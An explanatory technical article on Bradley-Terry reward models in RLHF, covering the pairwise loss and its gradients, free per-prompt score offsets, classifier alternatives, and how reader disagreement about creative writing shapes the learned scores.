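# Bradley-Terry reward models for subjective quality: what they learn, why training fails, and how their scores train a policy

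## Background: learning a score from comparisons

A Bradley-Terry reward model is a language model that assigns a text a single number. The higher the number, the more often readers should prefer that text to others written for the same prompt. Developers fit the model to pairs of texts in which a person has marked one as better. They then use its scores as the reward for training a second language model by reinforcement learning. In this procedure, the second model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The Bradley-Terry model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, statisticians who published the underlying formula in 1952.

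In RLHF, a reward model is any model that scores a text written in response to a prompt, as a stand-in for human judgment. The policy is the model being trained to write the texts. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over texts for each prompt. In a labelled pair, the chosen text is the one the reader preferred, and the rejected text is the other.

### What subjective quality means

A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it has no comparable way to check the quality of a short story. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which collects story comparisons from a Reddit writing forum, notes that writers who start from the same prompt can produce different stories that are equally valid. Quality is subjective when the only evidence for it is what readers prefer, and two competent readers can prefer different texts without either being wrong.

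How often they do so varies a great deal. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven trained students of English and psychology each compared 60 pairs of stories by leading language models. On average, two readers agreed on the better story 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the readers typically spent two to seven minutes on a pair, and all seven agreed on three of the pairs. The expert annotators in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) agreed far more often when they compared a newly trained model's stories with those of a small baseline model. Any two of them agreed between 76.8% and 84.8% of the time.

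Much of that difference probably comes from how much the two texts differed in quality. The students were choosing between closely matched systems. An earlier study with the same rubric mixed human stories with the output of much weaker models, and its readers' averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60, against about 0.27 for the students, where 1 is perfect consistency. Agreement also depends on who is reading. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test in which people picked the better of two excerpts. Readers with graduate training in creative writing reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) above 0.4, and lay readers' kappa was clearly lower. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) modelled the preferences of 101 readers from five datasets and found two broad groups. One, mostly lay readers, judged by readability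 and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to theme, rhetoric and how emotion develops through the story.

However, taste is not arbitrary. Fein and colleagues point out that creative writing courses assign much the same reading, and that expert writers in psychological studies largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose. A reward model can therefore learn something from readers' preferences, though the labels will often contradict one another.

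### Comparisons instead of marks

People who mark stories out of ten do not share a scale. Suppose one reader would give story A an 8 and story B a 7, while a stricter reader would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A, but if the generous reader sees only B and the strict reader sees only A, the marks put B ahead by two points. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), such scales can vary substantially between people, and within one person from one day to another, even after careful training. Comparisons avoid this problem because a reader can say which story is better without using a scale.

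Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured the effect in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two. They converted the numerical answers into comparisons to judge both groups the same way. Comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. When people estimated the distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers. The task closest to literary judgment was rating advertising taglines, which has no correct answers, so the researchers counted disagreements between people instead. The disagreement rate was only slightly lower with comparisons (29%) than with numbers (31%), but the median time fell from 342 seconds to 251. For creative work,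 then, this experiment gives stronger evidence that comparisons are faster than that they are more consistent.

Comparisons seem to help AI judges too. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five AI judges' pairwise comparisons matched people's emotional ratings of news items 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points better than direct scoring did.

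A rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison yields a single bit, so a reader who found A slightly better than B gives the same label as one who found it far better. Shah and colleagues show mathematically that comparisons are the better choice only when they are sufficiently less noisy than ratings. The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one text is than another from how often it wins the comparison.

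### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives every item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, judges should prefer A three times out of four. Since neural networks naturally output numbers that can be negative as well as positive, it is convenient to write each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, and to work with the score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives the second form:

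P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance that a reader prefers A. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. If A scores one point lower than the other text, its chance is 27%, because the two texts' chances add up to 100%.

Score gaps also add up, which makes the model a strong assumption about taste. If story A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, the model predicts that readers will prefer A to C 88% of the time, whatever the three stories are like. It cannot represent readers who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

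The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and no particular value means "good". *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of how to evaluate computer-generated gestures, warns that a poor item will win by a wide margin against a very poor one, but that doesn't mean it is of high quality.

### From handwriting to language models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had worked out the idea behind such scales in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). One of his examples was handwriting. An observer has an inner response to each specimen, which Thurstone called the discriminal process, and this response varies from one occasion to the next. The specimen that seems better on a given occasion wins the comparison, and from the proportion of wins one can infer how far apart the two specimens lie on the scale. Thurstone later called the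 method's unit of measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but added that the method provides formal checks of internal consistency.

A common version of Thurstone's model assumes that the responses follow a normal curve. Replacing the normal curve with the very similar logistic curve gives the Bradley-Terry formula. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied that formula in the 1920s to rank players from tournament results. Chess Elo ratings use the same model on a different scale, where one point of r equals about 174 Elo points.

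In these older uses, the statistician estimates a separate strength for each player or product from its record of wins and losses. With this method, a story that nobody has compared with anything would have no score. A reward model instead computes the score from the item's content, so it can score items that nobody has judged.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned rewards whose sum over a clip served as r. The researchers used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

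*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to text, using more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used the method to train InstructGPT on requests of many kinds. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The people who supplied the training comparisons agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so disagreement was part of the method well before anyone tried it on fiction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues state that the procedure fits a policy to the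 preferences of a specific group, mainly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

### How a language model produces a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, a vector that usually holds thousands of numbers. In ordinary use, a final layer turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from those scores come the probabilities of the next word. To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained model, remove this word-predicting layer and put in its place a linear layer with a single output:

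r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the text, h is the hidden state, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that h is usually the hidden state at the last token. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text. The constant b is the same for both texts in a pair, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves the dot product of w and the difference between the two hidden states.

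Stiennon and colleagues started the new layer from random values and the rest of the network from a model that could already summarise. With a pretrained network, the developer does not have to teach it English from preference pairs. Training can adjust all the weights, not only those in the new layer, as Fein and colleagues did with their story-scoring models. A bigger network is not always better, though. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training could be unstable at 175 billion.

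A model built this way is a scalar reward model; many papers, including *RRC* (2026), call it discriminative. The main alternative is a generative reward model, which keeps its word-predicting layer and outputs its judgment as words or tokens. Fein and colleagues trained two of these for fiction. Both received two stories side by side; one answered with a single letter, A or B, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. Developers can inspect written reasoning, whereas *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists the opacity of a single number as a weakness of scalar models. However, reinforcement learning needs a number for each text. A scalar model produces one directly, while a judgment about a pair must first be converted into numbers.

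### The pipeline

Developers start with a policy that can already do the task passably, usually one trained to imitate human examples, and sample several texts from it for each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues also included summaries from older models and from people, so that the comparisons covered a range of quality.

Next, people compare the texts, either two at a time or by ranking a larger set. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one careful reading yields many comparisons. But the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, memorising its training pairs at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

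The third step is to train the reward model to score chosen texts higher than rejected ones, using a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the formula does not fix a zero point, Stiennon and colleagues then shifted all the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

Finally, the policy writes new texts, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the model it started as. No person judges the texts at this stage, so a limited number of human comparisons can supply rewards for any number of new texts.

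Developers can then collect comparisons on the improved policy's output and repeat the process. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered in the game of Pong. The resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

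## The pairwise loss, step by step

The Bradley-Terry formula turns two texts' scores into the probability that a reader chooses one over the other. During training, the developer already knows which text the reader chose and needs scores that make this choice probable. The standard approach is maximum likelihood, which means picking the network weights that make the whole set of observed choices most probable.

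### From probability to loss

Take one labelled pair, with chosen text y_c and rejected text y_r, both written for prompt x. The score gap is the chosen text's score minus the rejected text's:

Δ = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

According to the model, the reader had a probability of σ(Δ) of making the choice that they in fact made. If the labels are independent of one another, the probability of all n choices together is the product σ(Δ₁) × σ(Δ₂) × … × σ(Δₙ). Multiplying thousands of numbers below 1 gives a result too small for a computer to store, so developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The same weights maximise both, because the logarithm always rises with its argument. Optimisers conventionally minimise, so the last step is to flip the sign and average over the pairs:

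L = −(1/n) × [ln σ(Δ₁) + ln σ(Δ₂) + … + ln σ(Δₙ)]

For a single pair, the loss is therefore −ln σ(Δ). Many papers write it as ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is the same quantity.

Lambert points out that maximising the average probability would be a different objective from minimising the average loss. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the readers' choices in two pairs, and another assigns 0.5 to both. Both models have an average probability of 0.5, but the first has an average loss of 2.31 and the second 0.69, because the logarithm makes the loss from a confident mistake large.

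This loss is a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression multiplies each of an item's features by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through the sigmoid. In a reward model the total is w · (h_c − h_r), so the features are the differences between the two texts' hidden states. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

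The idea of computing an item's score from its measured features predates language models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces it to a 1973 paper by Springall. The classical model, which gives every player a separate score, can also be written this way. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) represents each comparison as a list of numbers, with +1 for one player, −1 for the opponent and 0 for everyone else. Training a reward model, unlike fitting either of these models, usually changes the features as well as the weights on them.

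### How much one pair changes the scores

Suppose the model scores the chosen story 0.4 and the rejected story 0.1. The gap is 0.3, and σ(0.3) = 0.574, so the model gives the reader's choice a probability of 57.4%. The loss is −ln 0.574, or about 0.554.

To see what training does with this pair, differentiate the loss with respect to each score:

- for the chosen text: −(1 − σ(Δ))
- for the rejected text: +(1 − σ(Δ))

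Gradient descent moves against these slopes, so it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force. The size of the push, 1 − σ(Δ), is the gradient weight. It equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the reader did not make. Here it is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the chosen text | Loss | Gradient weight |
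|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

With a gap of 3, the model already ranks the pair correctly and with confidence, so the pair barely changes the weights. A wider gap would still reduce the loss, so the loss has no built-in stopping point. With a gap of −3, the model is confidently wrong, and the gradient with respect to the gap is about twenty times as large.

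The row for a gap of 0 gives the chance loss, ln 2 or about 0.693. A model that scores both texts the same has this loss, and a new reward model usually starts near it. A model can have a higher loss than this and still rank most pairs correctly. Suppose it ranks three pairs correctly with gaps of 3 and a fourth wrongly with a gap of −3. Its preference accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, is 75%, but the loss on the wrong pair is about 63 times the loss on each correct pair, which raises the average to 0.80.

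A gap of −3 can mean that the model scored the stories wrongly, that the reader clicked the wrong button, or that the reader had unusual taste. In all three cases, the formula pushes the scores hard towards the label. But the gradient weight can never exceed 1, so a single odd label pushes at most twice as hard as a pair with equal scores, which has a weight of 0.5.

These figures describe the gradient with respect to the scores. Training can change the scores only by changing the network's weights. For the final layer, the gradient is the gradient weight multiplied by the difference between the two responses' hidden states. If the hidden states are almost identical, even a large gradient weight has little effect.

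### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so it doesn't change the loss or the gradient weight either. The constant can differ between prompts. Zhao proves that if c(x) is any function of the prompt alone, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give the same preference probabilities.

Statisticians have long dealt with a milder form of this problem in tournaments. When matches link all the players, only one constant is free, and a convention can settle it. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, because that choice minimises the total variance of the estimates. In preference data for language models, readers only compare texts written for the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. If a story about a lighthouse scores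 5.1 and a story written for a different prompt, about a divorce, scores 0.4, the loss gives no reason to think the first is better. The scores are also not probabilities that a text is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a system that needs calibrated confidence, for instance to decide which requests to pass to another model, must add a separate step that converts scores into probabilities.

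A single network scores the texts for every prompt, so training cannot set each prompt's constant independently. If readers prefer natural dialogue in stories for many prompts, training will tend to raise the score of any story with natural dialogue, whatever its prompt. The scores can then give some information about how stories for different prompts compare. But if the network adds two points to every story written for a prompt about war, no training pair will correct this, because both stories in a pair answer the same prompt and get the same bonus.

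In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found signs of both effects. They pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, four per prompt, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six released reward models scored the pool, and the researchers kept the top 30% by each model's scores. The kept answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Next, the researchers subtracted from each score the model's average score for the other answers to the same prompt, which removes most of the prompt's offset and leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. The selections got worse for all six models. For the three trained on pairwise preferences, the average rating fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their offsets had held useful information even though the pairwise loss does not depend on them.

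On a second dataset, the average human rating hardly differed from prompt to prompt, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts. This suggests that much of the offset there was unrelated to quality as people rated it. A fixed threshold was also unreliable. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in part of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% in the second. These were helpfulness ratings, but there is no obvious reason for offsets to be less of a problem with fiction.

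A loss based on ratings does determine the offset, because adding 5 to every score would move the scores away from the ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same data with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with the term selected answers from the pool that were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model without it, although it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%).

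*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also trains on an absolute scale, using satisfaction signals from real conversations. It reports that its scores are more comparable across prompts than those of conventional reward models. In the test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, however, its selection was rated 3.24 on average, within the range of the other six. Absolute ratings of stories would also bring back the problem that readers don't share a scale.

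The free constants matter less when training a writing model, because the policy update usually depends on how texts for the same prompt score relative to one another. They do matter when a developer sets one quality threshold for all prompts or picks the best stories from a collection written for different prompts.

### Why the scale is different

Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. If every score doubles, the gap of 0.3 becomes 0.6 and the predicted preference rises from 57% to 65%. If readers choose the higher-scoring text 57% of the time, the doubled scores fit the data worse, and training will shrink them. Under the model, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that readers prefer the higher-scoring text, so a gap of 1.1 corresponds to odds of three to one, whatever the prompt.

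Sun and colleagues state the assumptions behind this. Each text has a fixed true score. A randomly drawn annotator perceives each score plus a personal bias for that text, and picks the text that seems better. If the difference between the annotator's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, the probability of choosing A is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). This distribution is bell-shaped, with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula from a more general model, also assuming logistic noise centred on the score difference.

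The spread of the readers' biases thus sets the unit of the score. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a gap of 1.8 means the stories differ by one standard deviation of reader noise. If a second group of readers has the same average opinion of each story but varies twice as much around it, a reward model trained on their choices should produce gaps half as large. A gap of 1 therefore need not represent the same difference in quality in two reward models.

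This holds only to the extent that the trained model's probabilities match how often readers choose each text. Sun and colleagues mention that neural classifiers are often overconfident, and an overconfident reward model sets the scores of two texts too far apart.

### Replacing the pairwise loss with a classifier

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that the learned scores put any two texts in the same order as the true scores. If a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, applying any strictly increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change which answer is kept.

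Nobody can observe the true scores, so the argument must rely on the labels. The researchers assume that annotators choose the truly better text at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. They then prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the labels will, with high probability, also agree with the true order. The conditions are demanding for subjective work. The model must disagree with fewer than 15% of the labels, and a useful guarantee also requires annotators to choose the better text more than 90% of the time on most pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers disagreed with one another too often for any model to predict their labels that well, so for fiction the argument is better treated as motivation than as a guarantee.

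The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to pursue order consistency. It requires that swapping the two texts flip the sign of the gap between their scores. Sun and colleagues drop this constraint. They split each pair into two separate examples, label the chosen text 1 and the rejected text 0, and train an ordinary classifier on them. They then use the classifier's logit (the number that goes into the final sigmoid) as the reward.

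This classifier estimates how likely a text is to win against a random opponent. Sun and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model is true, the logit of that probability is at least r minus a constant. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) relies on this result to treat a classifier's logits as rewards for reasoning steps. If the texts face the same mix of opponents, a higher r always means a higher chance of winning, so a perfect classifier would rank them in the same order as r. The lower bound alone does not show that the logits rank texts correctly.

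Unlike the pairwise loss, the classifier's loss also changes when the same constant is added to both scores. With scores of 0.4 and 0.1, its total loss for the two texts is 1.26. Adding 5 to both scores raises the loss to 5.11, because the rejected text now has a logit of 5.1 and a label of 0. However, every prompt contributes as many chosen texts as rejected ones, so the classifier learns how a text compares with others for its prompt, and a weak story among weaker ones can still get a high score.

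Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used:

- six base models that wrote the answers: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on example answers
- two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness
- three ways of choosing which answers to compare
- six levels of label noise, with 5% to 38% of labels wrong
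- four amounts of data, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons
- three reward models: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network as a classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees
- five random seeds.

Simulated annotators, not people, labelled the answers. Their labels were based on "true" scores from an existing reward model, and they made more mistakes when two scores were close. To test each trained reward model, the researchers took the answer it scored highest out of 500 for each prompt and looked up that answer's true score.

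The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At the default noise level, the classifiers did better at every amount of data.

The experiment is only weak evidence for preferring the classifier for creative writing, where labels are noisy. Its simulated annotators shared one true ranking and differed only through random error, whereas real readers can differ systematically in taste. The reward models were small and worked on fixed numerical summaries of the texts, while developers usually train the whole language model. Picking the best of 500 depends only on the order of the scores, so the test could not reveal any harm from badly sized gaps between scores.

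The same study also tried comparing answers to different prompts. This improved the results, most of all when the answers to any one prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons would also link the separate groups of answers and so determine the offsets between their scores. But the labels came from a reward model whose scores the researchers assumed were comparable across prompts. If people provide the labels, a reader who compares a ghost story with a love story may only be reporting which genre they like.

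### When ranking is not enough

Reinforcement learning usually depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Many algorithms make a text more likely if it scores above the average of several texts for the same prompt. Suppose three stories score 0, 1.2 and 2. The average is 1.07, so the middle story becomes more likely. If the top story scores 10 instead, the order is the same but the average is 3.73, so the middle story becomes less likely.

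The penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect. Zhao derives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty. It multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r/β), where β is the penalty's weight, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore train quite different policies if their reward gaps differ. With β = 0.5 and two stories that start out equally likely, a reward gap of 1 makes the higher-scoring story about 7 times as likely, and a gap of 2 makes it about 55 times as likely.

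The size of a preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares a risky action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic with a safe one that is always mediocre. Knowing the order of the three outcomes is not enough to determine which action is better. A developer faces the same problem when choosing between a writing model whose stories are mostly excellent but sometimes fail and one whose stories are reliably decent.

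A single label gives only the direction of a preference, so some methods add information about its strength. Lambert describes how Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the sigmoid, using a larger margin when annotators had a stronger preference. With a margin of 3, the chosen text must lead by 3 points to bring the loss down to 0.693. The score gap is then no longer the logarithm of the odds. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing benefits.

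Kaufmann and colleagues instead use signs of how strong a preference is, such as response time, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Their method ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as all those by one annotator, and trains the model to put a wider gap between the two scores when the decision was faster. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. With stories, much of the response time is reading time, so the groups would probably also have to account for length.

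## What the scores mean when readers disagree

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gap between two scores gives the odds that a reader will prefer one text to the other. Fiction readers' preferences violate the model's assumptions in several ways, but training still gives every story a score. The meaning of that score then depends on who the readers were and which stories they compared.

### What a single score assumes

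The model scores all the texts for a prompt on one scale, so the preference rates it predicts for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C. Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a funeral, and readers compare a farce, an elegy and a ghost story. If 60% prefer the farce to the elegy and 70% prefer the elegy to the ghost story, a model that matches both rates must predict that 78% prefer the farce to the ghost story, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5). But even if every reader ranks the three consistently, the real figure could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, depending on how many readers hold each ranking.

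The model also requires a consistent order, which rules out circular preferences. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, explains that circular preferences can arise systematically when items have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. A reader might prefer story A to B for its plot, B to C for its prose, and C to A for its ending.

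The formula doesn't allow for ties, because the two texts' chances of being preferred must add up to 100%. A reader who finds two stories equally good has to pick one, or the developer has to drop the pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on two datasets of chatbot answers in which several people had judged each pair. On pairs that most of them considered a tie, models trained on the majority's verdicts still predicted a 66% or 67% chance that a reader would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

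Finally, the model treats readers as interchangeable and their disagreements as random error, which is implausible for matters of taste. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies commonly find that individual taste explains at least half of the variance in aesthetic judgments. In the two chatbot datasets, annotators disagreed by more than a slight preference on 39% and 24% of pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and often found more than one cause per pair. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements, and answer length to 38% and 44%. Aesthetic taste contributed to 14% and 22%, mostly in requests for creative writing. In one pair, annotators disagreed over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

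### What a set of comparisons contains

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the comparison data, whereas most analyses of the Bradley-Terry model assume that true scores exist and examine how well training recovers them. For any two texts that readers compared, the preference probability is the share of those comparisons that the first text won. If readers compared A with B ten times and chose A six times, the probability is 0.6. This number exists whether the labels came from one reader, a thousand readers or an AI system, and whether or not anybody had a score in mind.

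A Bradley-Terry model can represent these probabilities only under a strict condition. There must be a positive number h for each text such that, for every pair that readers compared,

(how often A beat B) / (how often B beat A) = h(A) / h(B)

The number h is the strength p of the original formula, and its logarithm is the score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent test, which adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the model these are r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), so they must sum to zero, and the same must hold for every longer loop. Data can pass this test without measuring quality. The same paper notes that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits Bradley-Terry scores perfectly.

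Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of producing data that always meets the condition. Suppose that for each prompt the chosen text comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected text comes independently from another, p₋. The chance of seeing A beat B is then proportional to p₊(A) × p₋(B), and the chance of seeing B beat A to p₊(B) × p₋(A). Dividing the first by the second gives h(A)/h(B) with h = p₊/p₋, so the score is

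r(x, y) = ln [ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ]

On this reading, the score measures how much more typical a text is of winners than of losers. A story that is three times as likely to appear among the winners as among the losers scores ln 3, or about 1.1, and one that is equally likely to appear in either group scores 0. Sun and colleagues' classifier also estimates this ratio, since it learns to tell chosen texts from rejected ones. If winners and losers are independent, the classifier and the pairwise loss should therefore give the same scores, up to a constant.

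Developers can get this independence by using a good writer for one side of each pair and a bad writer for the other. When a reader picks between two stories from the same model, the winner and loser are usually not independent, because a weak story tends to win only when its opponent is weaker still. The Bradley-Terry model may still fit such data, since independence is sufficient but not necessary. The warning sign that Pukdee and colleagues single out is a chosen text made by editing the rejected one, such as an editor's revision of a draft.

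### The closest fit

When the condition fails, the network still minimises its loss, and Pukdee and colleagues prove what it then finds. The average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = constant + average over compared pairs of KL(actual preference, predicted preference)

The constant depends only on the readers and is the noise floor, which matters later for diagnosing a loss that does not fall. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the extra loss from predicting with the model's probability instead of the actual one. It is zero only when the two are equal. Training therefore searches for the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the readers' actual preferences, with each pair weighted by the number of times readers compared it.

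The researchers checked this on artificial data. They started with preferences that followed a known set of scores, then distorted the preferences so that no scores could represent them exactly but the known scores were still the closest fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the known ones in both versions. The predicted preferences were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the original data and 6.6 on the distorted data. More data cannot remove all of the error on the distorted data, because no set of scores can match those preferences exactly.

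Limited data also causes errors. Whether these errors spoil a ranking depends partly on the margin, the true gap between two texts' scores. The model ranks a pair correctly as long as the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin. Whether the errors spoil a ranking also depends on connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons determine the scores of the texts that the model will later rank. Connectivity is low when two very different scoring functions agree about the training pairs but disagree about the test texts. In the classical case, where each text has its own score, connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the texts together. If readers compare farces only with farces and elegies only with elegies, connectivity is zero, and no amount of such data will show how a farce compares with an elegy.

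In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues varied which texts served as the rejected ones. Connectivity and accuracy were both poor when the rejected texts were nearly always very weak or nearly always very strong. Raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough. They then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers, with an existing reward model supplying the test labels:

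| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but outperformed the two safety-oriented datasets, probably because its comparisons covered the test material better. However, the comparison includes only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

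Creative writing can have both problems. Stories by closely matched writers have small margins. A developer can get larger margins by pairing every strong story with a weak one, but these comparisons give little information about how the strong stories rank against each other. A policy that improves during training will mostly produce strong stories.

### When the majority's favourite comes second

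Suppose 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every reader votes according to their ranking, and readers compare all three pairs equally often. A then gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, while B gets every vote against C. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these results, because A's equal lead over B and C means that B and C have equal scores, which implies an even split between them.

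The closest fit gives A a score of 0, B about 0.31 and C about −1.24:

| Comparison | Actual preference | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first and predicts that only 42% of readers prefer A to B, although 60% do. This happens because the gradient is zero when each story's predicted win shares add up to the same total as its actual shares, even if the individual shares differ. A's actual shares against B and C total 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and its predicted shares total 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2. B's total is higher, at 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, because every reader prefers it to C.

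Only the totals have to match, so the model can fit a single pair badly. On the A–B pair, its loss is 0.736, worse than the chance loss of 0.693. The model also falls short of the best possible preference accuracy, since its ranking agrees with 67% of the labels and the ranking A, B, C would agree with 73%.

These totals are the points in a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. A gets two points from 60% of the readers and none from the rest, which averages 1.2. B gets 1.4 and C gets 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if readers compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry training always ranks texts by their Borda count. Their theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such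 as who the reader was or which criterion they applied.

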